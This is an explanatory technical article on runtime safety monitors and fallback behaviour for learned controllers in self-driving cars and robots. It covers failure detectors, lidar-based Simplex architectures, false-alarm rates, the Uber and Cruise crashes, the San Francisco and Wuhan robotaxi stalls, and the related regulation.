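Much research has focused on out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should instead catch wrong outputs, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

It is also unclear when an input becomes unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. A monitor that rejected every image at the first brightening step would discard four correct answers for each mistake it caught.

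They then tested an imaginary detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, using 54 combinations of test images and networks. In some tests, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, so all its answers about them were wrong. Even then, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and deliberate attacks.

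The 7% probably understates the share of errors that would be missed in a real vehicle, because that share depends on how common unfamiliar images are. If a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 94% of the errors when the test contains equal numbers of both. When only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches about 14%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images.

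Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch. They compared six real monitors and found that the rankings for detecting unfamiliar images and for detecting errors differed, so the best monitor for the first task may not be the best for the second. Engineers working on aircraft landing systems have adopted this distinction, for example in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026).

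Measured error rates are reliable only if the test images represent what the machine will encounter. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that engineers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on normal data but not the share of out-of-scope situations it detects, since nobody has a representative sample of them. Simple checks are an exception because engineers can defend an estimate of that share, even if it is modest. Suppose a network is approved only for Germany, and driving abroad accounts for half of all out-of-scope use. A position check that works 99% of the time then detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use.

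### Failure detectors for robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. Rejecting everything unfamiliar would therefore block many attempts that would have succeeded.

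*SAFE* instead trains a small network on the model's internal values during successful and failed runs. The network then scores how likely each new run is to fail. The paper compares this with other detectors on simulated tasks that were not used to train them. It measures how often a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where random guessing would give 50%.

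| Type of detector | Best average result on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the model's output (tested on only two of the four set-ups) | 62% |
| Disagreement between repeated samples of the next movement | 71% |
| Consistency of movement plans over time | 74% |
| Unfamiliarity of the model's internal values | 74% |
| *SAFE* | 78% |

Even the best detector therefore ranks the wrong run higher more than a fifth of the time.

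Engineers need a threshold to turn a score into an alarm, and most recent papers choose it by conformal prediction. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a simple version. It records 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If a new successful run is comparable with those 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm.

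That 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have recorded. The 19 runs could all happen to have low scores, which would set the threshold too low. There is a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the threshold causes false alarms in more than a tenth of successful runs. The guarantee also covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

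Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested failure detectors on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. With a model called π0, *SAFE* scored 0.41, and their own version, which also trains on altered scenes and reworded instructions, scored 0.54. A detector that always predicts failure would have scored 0.73.

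This comparison slightly favors constant alarms. About 58% of the runs must have failed for constant alarms to score so well, and the detectors' results are averages over nine thresholds, some of them poor choices. With another model, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81 and constant alarms 0.77, but an advantage of 0.04 over a detector that never lets the robot work is a weak basis for a safety function.

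Some good results may also come from a flaw in the tests. A simulated run usually stops when the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time is up. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that run length alone perfectly separated successes from failures on its benchmark. When the paper compared only the first five planning steps of every run, its detectors scored between 44% and 63% on the measure that *SAFE* uses. The paper did not check whether other published detectors benefit from the same flaw. One version of *SAFE* adds up its scores over time, so it would benefit if the compared runs differed in length.

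### Perception Simplex: a lidar check with a proof

The monitor in *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) only has to determine whether something solid is in the car's way. An ordinary lidar algorithm can do this, so the monitor does not use statistical detectors. The car can avoid a collision without identifying the object as a person or a lorry.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. The lowest beams hit the road in front of the car, and higher ones land further away. The Depth Clustering algorithm goes up the stack and computes the slope between each pair of neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is 0 degrees, and on the back of a lorry it is 90. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

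Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle. The line from the last point on the road to the lower point on the obstacle has some slope $\alpha$, and the line between the two points on the obstacle has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes first by $\alpha$ and then by $90° - \alpha$. At least one of these changes must be 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree threshold, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if $\alpha$ is above 10 degrees.

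The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to catch enough of them. Bansal and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable height at each distance and drew a straight line above all the results. The algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle for which

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $y$ is the obstacle's height, $x$ its distance, and $k$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Nobody can write down a comparable line for a neural network.

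The proof needs three conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a measurable signal. Fog, rain and very transparent or absorbent surfaces can violate this. By the paper's estimate, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which means less than 20 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres.
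- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. For the main lidar on Waymo's cars, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, so other sensors have to cover that area.

The detection distance determines how fast the car may drive. If $D$ is the distance available for stopping, $a$ the braking deceleration and $L$ the computing delay, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

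For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed of 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h) from an obstacle height of 0.75 metres, braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The proof covers an obstacle that low only out to about 21 metres, so the formula implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres, even though the lidar's range was 100 metres.

The delay of 0.01 seconds looks too short, because the lidar algorithm and the fault check together took up to 0.048 seconds in the paper's measurements. Correcting the delay lowers the limit only to 17.4 metres per second. With the 0.35-second delay from the earlier braking example, which includes sensing and the build-up of brake pressure, the limit would be 15.4 metres per second.

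The monitor compares the lidar's obstacles with those found by the learned perception software. If the software has missed one that the car could hit within its stopping time, the monitor overrides it and brakes to a full stop. The monitor does not check how the car responds to obstacles the software has detected. If a deer jumps onto the road and the network detects it, the learned controller stays in control, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving into another vehicle might be worse and the monitor cannot compare the two outcomes. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

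Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison matched 7,402. The team inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two, and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. This is encouraging, but the same people designed the system and judged the doubtful cases, and many of the 7,565 are the same vehicles in successive frames.

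They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a parked vehicle. When they deleted the parked vehicle from the network's output, the car did as well at speeds below 17.71 metres per second as a car that braked from the first moment, but it had more collisions above that speed. The monitor's false detections caused some extra braking in normal driving.

### Synergistic Simplex: letting the two sides cooperate

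Perception Simplex brakes for obstacles that a human driver would pass, because the lidar algorithm has no information about lanes. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this needless braking by sending information both ways between the monitor and the learned software.

In one approach, when the monitor rejects a command, it sends the learned planner the positions of the obstacles and requests a new command. The car carries out the new command if it passes the check and brakes otherwise.

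The safety theorem for this exchange assumes that the check never approves an unsafe command, that the car starts in the recoverable set, and that the conditions for the lidar proof hold. The theorem follows easily from these assumptions because every command the car carries out has either passed the check or come from the safe controller. But the theorem treats the car's state as fixed while the planner computes again, so a real system would need a time limit for the second attempt.

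In the other direction, the safety layer uses outputs from the learned software, which safety engineers normally forbid. The paper sorts these outputs by how they relate to the learned obstacle detector:

| Learned output | May the safety layer use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle detector depends on it, for example shared image preprocessing | No | One fault could mislead both the detector and the safety layer |
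| It depends on the obstacle detector, for example a driving plan | No | It would create a loop that the proof does not cover |
| Neither depends on the other, for example lane detection | Yes | A fault in the obstacle detector does not affect it |

When it has lane information, the safety layer brakes only for missed obstacles in the car's own lane. It releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest. The theorem is that the car remains safe if obstacle detection fails, provided that lane detection and the sensors work and the obstacles are stationary.

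The difficult case is when both fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error causes an accident by itself, $f_2$ the probability that an unprotected car hits an obstacle its network has missed, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The accident probabilities are then

$$P_{\text{Perception}} = f_1, \qquad P_{\text{Synergistic}} = f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

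The added risk can be large. If $f_1$ is 0.1, $f_2$ is 0.9 and $f_3$ is 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to about 51%, compared with 91% for a car without a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal and point out that neither design promises safety in this case.

How often two functions fail together depends on whether their failures share a cause. The paper counts two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, but glare on the camera could still affect both. In its main test, lane and obstacle detection came from the same neural network, TransFuser++. An engineer should therefore ask for evidence that the two rarely fail together before relying on the theorem.

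The main test was 60 runs in the CARLA simulator, ten for each entry below. In every run, the learned controller behaved as if it had missed a stationary obstacle.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information only | No collisions, no routes completed | 7 routes completed |

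Lane information clearly reduced needless stops. But the team assumed that lane detection always worked, so the runs did not test the danger of it failing. TransFuser++ cannot accept obstacle positions from outside, so the team tested the requests for a new command separately, in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of the 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane. Nobody has yet tested both directions of the exchange together.

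### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose a monitor checks for danger ten times a second and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 safe checks. An hour contains 36,000 checks, so if they are independent, the monitor raises

$$36{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 3.6 \text{ false alarms per hour}$$

If a hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours, the monitor raises about 3,600 false alarms for each true one, even if it never misses a hazard. For half of the alarms to be true, it could raise only one false alarm in 36 million checks.

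The conformal thresholds for robot policies look worse by this measure. If a task takes 30 seconds, a robot completes up to 120 an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate per task means up to six false alarms an hour. That may be acceptable for a robot arm that pauses and asks for help, but not for a car that brakes hard on a motorway.

Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response by a tenth of a second. The reduction is limited because the checks are not independent: a shiny road sign that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next check, waiting for the second one removes only half of the false episodes, whereas independent checks would reduce false alarms to about one in 2,800 hours. Longer waits remove more, but the car keeps moving towards any real obstacle in the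 meantime.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

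The software then held back its braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to confirm the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. The operator had been looking at a phone. Volvo's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's computer was driving.

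The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second when the software recognised the danger, with roughly 22 metres left. Even braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 25 metres to stop, so immediate braking would probably have made the impact much slower without preventing it. The changing classifications mattered more, because they had delayed the response by more than four seconds, in which the car could easily have stopped.

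Bansal and colleagues cite this crash as a reason to separate obstacle detection from classification. A lidar check like theirs would not have depended on whether the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle or a vehicle. However, she was walking into the car's path, and their guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The car was also driving faster than the 17.71 metres per second they calculated for their simulated lidar.

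## What should the machine do after the learned controller is disconnected?

The corridor rover should stop, because nobody is driving behind it and it can block the corridor until a person comes.

A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. A driver who approaches at 130 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 163 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary car until it is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at nearly 100 km/h. On a city street at 50 km/h, the same driver would need only 37 metres to stop.

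Fallback is harder for aircraft than for cars because it has to end in a landing. Even a multicopter can hover only until its battery runs out. The flight controls, navigation and power must therefore keep working all the way to the landing site. If that is ten minutes away, they have to last about a hundred times as long as a car needs for an emergency stop.

### The minimal risk condition

The minimal risk condition is the state in which an automated vehicle should end up, and the minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets it there. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, describes the condition as a stable, stopped one that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe the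 condition as the least risky state available at the time, which may still be unacceptable. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports a similar distinction between this condition and a safe state, in which the risk is below an accepted threshold.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, wants the definition to set a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car arguably should not count as Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. It would belong in Level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over.

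Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that judges such stops by how often they happen, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. A rough formula for the expected number of crashes is

$$H = N\,(p + \lambda T)$$

where $N$ is the number of fallback manoeuvres, $p$ the chance that the manoeuvre itself causes a crash, $\lambda$ the chance of a crash for each minute the car stands still, and $T$ the number of minutes until it leaves.

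Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit. On the hard shoulder the chance is 1 in 50,000 per minute, but driving there carries a one-off crash risk of 1 in 500. If help takes 20 minutes, the total crash risk is about 2% for staying in the lane and 0.24% for moving. Moving is safer whenever the wait exceeds about two minutes. But if damaged steering raises the risk of the move to 1 in 20, the car should stay where it is unless the wait exceeds about 51 minutes.

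These figures are invented, and a real operator would not have them either. Kröger and Brettin list several ways a short move can go wrong. The remote connection could drop halfway, the car could swerve into a faster lane, or the move could surprise other drivers who expected the car to stay where it was.

### Degraded modes

A car with a fault may not have to stop immediately. It could continue at reduced speed, restrict itself to easier roads, pull over, or stop in its lane. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that the equipment that has to survive depends on whether the car continues its trip or only has to stop. A plausible division looks like this:

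| Mode | Sensors | Computing | Power | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Enough on every side to cover the shorter stopping distance | A complete driving system, possibly a slower one | Main supply, plus a backup that lasts long enough to stop | Steering, motor and brakes, possibly weaker than normal |
| Reduced area | Whatever the permitted roads require, plus reliable positioning | A complete driving system and a map of the permitted roads | Main supply, plus a backup that lasts long enough to stop | Steering, motor and brakes |
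| Pulling over | Ahead, to the side and behind | Lane and obstacle detection, and a planner that can find a gap and a stopping place | One supply for a few minutes | Steering, brakes and usually the motor |
| Stopping in lane | Wheel speed, and ideally a forward distance sensor | The safe controller, with a stored path to follow | One supply for several seconds, then enough for hazard lights | One braking channel, enough steering to stay in lane, and a parking brake |

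The right speed limit depends on what has failed. A car with the 0.35-second delay and 6 metres per second squared of braking from the earlier examples can stop for a stationary obstacle from 117 km/h if its sensors cover 100 metres. If the long-range lidar fails and the remaining sensors cover 30 metres, the limit falls to 61 km/h. If the sensors still work but the car loses half its braking force, the limit is 84 km/h.

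On a motorway, driving at 61 km/h is dangerous because of the traffic behind, so the car should use this mode only to reach the next exit. Restricting where the car can drive works similarly. Developers approve an automated vehicle for an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions it can handle. Kröger and Brettin cite proposals for smaller domains that still apply after a fault, and others for rare conditions such as frost, in which the car would drive more slowly.

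The first three modes all require the car to understand traffic, which was the learned controller's job. If the monitor has disconnected that controller and the safe controller can only brake, stopping in lane is the only mode left. A car that should pull over by itself after losing its neural network needs a second driving system, or at least enough independent perception to cross a lane. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* notes that definitions differ on which system performs the minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, assigns it to the automated driving system itself, while one researcher assigns it to a separate system. Only the separate system helps if the driving system itself has failed.

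### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human-driven Nissan had just knocked into its path. The car stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath it. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
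|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would have avoided any contact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect, while the car is still moving |
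| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Without the wheel slip, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 30 metres.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains how the software chose its response to a collision. The car would either stay put or pull out of traffic, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software misread this collision as a lateral one, so the car pulled over. The investigators found no broken hardware and no software faults in the usual sense, because every component had worked as designed but with incorrect information about what had happened.

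The sensors were poorly placed to supply that picture. The lidar could not see the area close to the bumper. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them. A monitor that checked only for obstacles in the car's path would probably have missed her too, because she was under the car.

Koopman recommends that after any collision the vehicle wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is certain, including anyone under the vehicle. A twentieth of a second was too short for anyone to intervene. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. The reports do not establish this, but it seems plausible.

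Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the car where it was. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 150 miles a day would reach the lower figure in 17 days. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had ceased operations.

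### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Cruise's car would have done less harm if it had waited for a person, but when many of Waymo's cars waited on 20 December 2025, they blocked parts of the same city.

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may go. In such remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike, the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

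Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights flashing and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo was slow to say how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a January hearing, a company representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders, but declined to give numbers or a timeline, saying they were trade secrets. By March, city officials were citing Waymo data that showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Dividing this figure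 by the 7,000 signals would not give a failure rate, because one car could stop several times and some may have stopped only because another car blocked them.

All of this could happen without a fault in the cars. Waymo introduced the confirmation check as a precaution during its early deployment, and says it worked in smaller outages. The company now plans to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce confirmation requests in the next power cut, but it may not help in an earthquake, when the roads may also have changed.

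### Stalled cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that traffic police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. The police said that all passengers had left the cars safely and nobody was hurt. Their preliminary finding was a system failure, but the exact cause was still under investigation.

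A traffic officer said in a video published by the news outlet The Paper that the failure affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts the company's Wuhan fleet at about 400, so if both figures are right, at least about a quarter of it stopped.

The most specific explanation, published in July in iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk response that stopped them where they were. The article also reports several rear-end collisions, which the police statement does not mention. iFeng names no source for either claim. Passengers said customer service had told them the network was at fault, which gives the first claim some support. But in September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that the company had still not published the cause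 or the changes it had made, so lost contact is a plausible explanation but not an official finding.

The passengers' experiences also show why a stationary car is not always a safe place. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* relays the story of one man whose car sat in the middle of an elevated road, with lorries passing at speed on both sides. The emergency button did not connect him to anyone. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the roadside, but he still did not dare to get out. Only Baidu can explain why the car did not pull over at once. Another passenger reached customer service within seconds and left through a working door.

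### When every car uses the fallback at once

Developers usually design a fallback for one car in ordinary traffic, where human drivers can steer around it, a remote employee is free to look at it, and a recovery crew can fetch it. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reports the view in Chinese media that a safe stop can be the right response for one car but endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars do it at once.

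Average failure rates don't distinguish cars that stop independently from cars that stop together. If 400 cars each stop about once a year for unrelated reasons, the city has roughly one stranded car a day. If a shared trigger stops all 400 on the same evening once a year, the average is the same, but nobody can get through. The shared trigger was a power cut in San Francisco and some kind of system failure in Wuhan. Duplicate computers and brakes would not have helped in either city, because the problem was how the cars responded, and every copy would have responded the same way.

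The same effect delays remote assistance. Suppose 800 cars ask for help simultaneously, 100 employees are on duty, and each request takes one minute. The employees answer 100 cars per minute, so the last group gets its answer after eight minutes and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. If the same 800 requests had been spread over eight hours, two employees could have handled most of them without much delay, so the operator could reasonably have thought that 100 were more than enough.

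Real requests also keep coming. If 120 arrive per minute, the same 100 employees fall behind by 20 requests every minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach an employee.

Waiting cars can generate more requests by blocking other robotaxis, which Smith noticed in the images from San Francisco. If every ten requests lead to six further ones, the original 800 become

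$$\frac{800}{1 - 0.6} = 2{,}000$$

and the employees need 20 minutes. If every request led to one more, the queue would never clear.

More staff would shorten the queue, but the order in which they answer requests also matters. Smith speculates that operators have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, and that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first, though Waymo mentions only a backlog. Still, helping the car at the front of a blocked lane may free the nine behind it, and a system that treats each car separately could leave that car until last.

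A second remedy is a time limit, after which the car acts without an answer. At a dark junction, a car that has waited 30 seconds could look for a place to pull over. After a collision, it should stay still until it gets an answer, because Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian when it tried to pull over after a crash. Neither "wait for a person" nor "clear the road" is right in both cases, so the software has to work out which case it is in.

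A roadside may not have room for many vehicles to pull over at once, which is partly why Kröger and Brettin restrict their analysis to private cars. A fleet operator could reserve parking places in advance and send the cars there in small groups.

Having every car stop when it loses contact with the cloud also creates a security problem, because anyone who can jam the network can stop the fleet without breaking into a single car. A jammer has much less to gain if cars can continue to a safe parking place without a connection. That requires working sensors and an independent driving system, so it costs more than a simple stop.

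### What the rules require

China's planned mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems comes closest to addressing the Wuhan problem. It would require a car to control itself sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. iFeng reports that the drafters completed the version for approval on 16 June 2026. The standard would not let a car pass the problem to remote staff, but "sensibly" leaves open whether an immediate stop in lane could ever comply.

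The UN already has a narrower rule, Regulation No. 157, for cars that keep their lane automatically while a driver stands by. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must stop with its hazard lights on, and it may not drive off again without manual input. UN negotiators scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. A new UN regulation enters into force at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so even if the broader regulation were approved in June, it would not have been binding by October.

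The US has no federal performance standard for fallback. Manufacturers assess their own systems, and NHTSA can order or prompt a recall when it finds a defect. According to an opinion piece in Streetsblog, the agency warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, and later that month said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

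States have moved sooner. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new regulations that will require licences and emergency response plans. California's AB 1777, a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, lets emergency officials tell an operator to keep its fleet out of an area and gives the operator two minutes to pass on the instruction. It is one of the few rules written for fleets rather than single cars, but an instruction to leave does nothing for cars that cannot move or have lost their connection.

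Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters in a report carried by Cyprus Mail that operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, to show they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations.

### Who may let the car drive again

A monitor can return control to the learned controller automatically after a brief intervention, but a car that has reached a minimal risk condition usually needs someone's permission to leave it. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles let the car leave only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, is stricter and always requires human interaction.

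German and Swiss rules define the human's role in more detail. In both countries, as Kröger and Brettin explain, the remote operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes for returning to traffic and accepts one. In Germany, the operator can also suggest a manoeuvre at the car's request, but the car carries it out only if it passes the car's own checks. In Switzerland, if the car can't drive away by itself, only a person at the scene may move it.

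Germany's double check prevents a careless operator or a faulty car from acting alone, but it also allows each to reject the other's proposals indefinitely. Smith suggests this might explain what happened in San Francisco, where the cars may have rejected whatever the staff proposed, although nothing Waymo has published supports this.

The operator's job is hard even when the two agree. After long periods with nothing to do, the operator has to understand a scene quickly, perhaps with several cars waiting. Most of the information comes from the car's own sensors, and a sensor fault may be why the car stopped. If the camera failed, for example, the operator cannot use it to check that the road is clear.

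Clearing the cause of a stop may not be enough to resume driving either. Suppose heavy rain forces a car onto the hard shoulder of a motorway, and the rain then stops. The car works, but it would have to accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic, and Kröger and Brettin note that the operator may reasonably leave it where it is. The rules also don't say what to do about partial failures, such as a car that still drives but has lost its backup power supply. In some of their scenarios, every option has an unacceptable risk. They conclude that a car perhaps should not be allowed to drive itself on a road where it has no acceptable place to stop, even if it can handle the road.

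When a whole fleet has stopped, the decision to resume service passes from the operator to the company and the authorities. Waymo resumed service a day after the power cut. Apollo Go reappeared in three districts of Wuhan only in August, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), about four months after the stoppage. In between, Sing Tao Headline cited Bloomberg's unnamed sources as saying that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that robotaxi authorisations were in force again by late July. Baidu has not published the cause, so outsiders cannot check whether the cars that returned would stop in the road again if the same thing happened.

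## What happened when whole systems of this kind were built and tested?

Waymo and Baidu publish little about their cars' software, so we can learn little from the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan about how well a monitor and a safe controller work together. Academic prototypes are smaller but much easier to examine. Nesti and colleagues, most of them at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, built two, the pendulum and the corridor rover used as examples so far.

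Each machine has one AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip. A hypervisor called CLARE divides it into a "rich domain", which runs Linux and the neural network, and a "safe domain", which runs the monitor and the safe controller and handles the motor commands.

### The Sant'Anna pendulum

A motor turns a horizontal arm, and a pole swings freely at the end of it. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. This is a good test of timing because the pole falls so quickly, though Nesti and colleagues admit that the task doesn't need a neural network.

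The state $x$ consists of four numbers: the angles of the arm and the pole, and the speed at which each is changing. Every 4 milliseconds, a control task reads the sensors, sends the state to the network and sends a command to the motor. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and has a higher priority. The network may stay in control only while

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1$$

where $P$ describes an ellipsoid inside the recoverable set, found by the Lyapunov method described earlier. Once the safe controller has taken over, the network gets control back when the value falls below 0.1. The value grows with the square of the deviation, so the pendulum first has to return to within about a third of the distance to the boundary. Nesti and colleagues chose this threshold by trial. When they pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose its balance, the safe controller steadied it, and the network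 then resumed.

The monitor tests only the pendulum's present state, so a bad command can carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. Its guarantee requires testing the predicted next state instead. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left the prediction out because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

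The second reason is the best of these, but it needs to be quantified. In simulations that sampled the ellipsoid's boundary and varied the model's parameters by 5%, the safe controller recovered from every state tested. This supports the choice of ellipsoid, but it does not show how far outside the ellipsoid a bad command could push the pendulum in 4 milliseconds, or whether the safe controller could still recover from there. Switching to the safe controller at 0.8 instead of 1 would have added a margin without extra computing, though someone would still have to work out whether 0.8 was low enough.

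Nesti and colleagues also timed each step 10,000 times:

| Step | Longest time observed |
|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 2.4 µs |
| Sending the state to the network's partition | 3.7 µs |
| Reading the network's command | 3.2 µs |
| Computing $x^{\mathsf T} P x$ | 0.4 µs |
| Deciding which controller is in charge | 3.1 µs |
| Full round trip, including Linux and the network | 3,976 µs |

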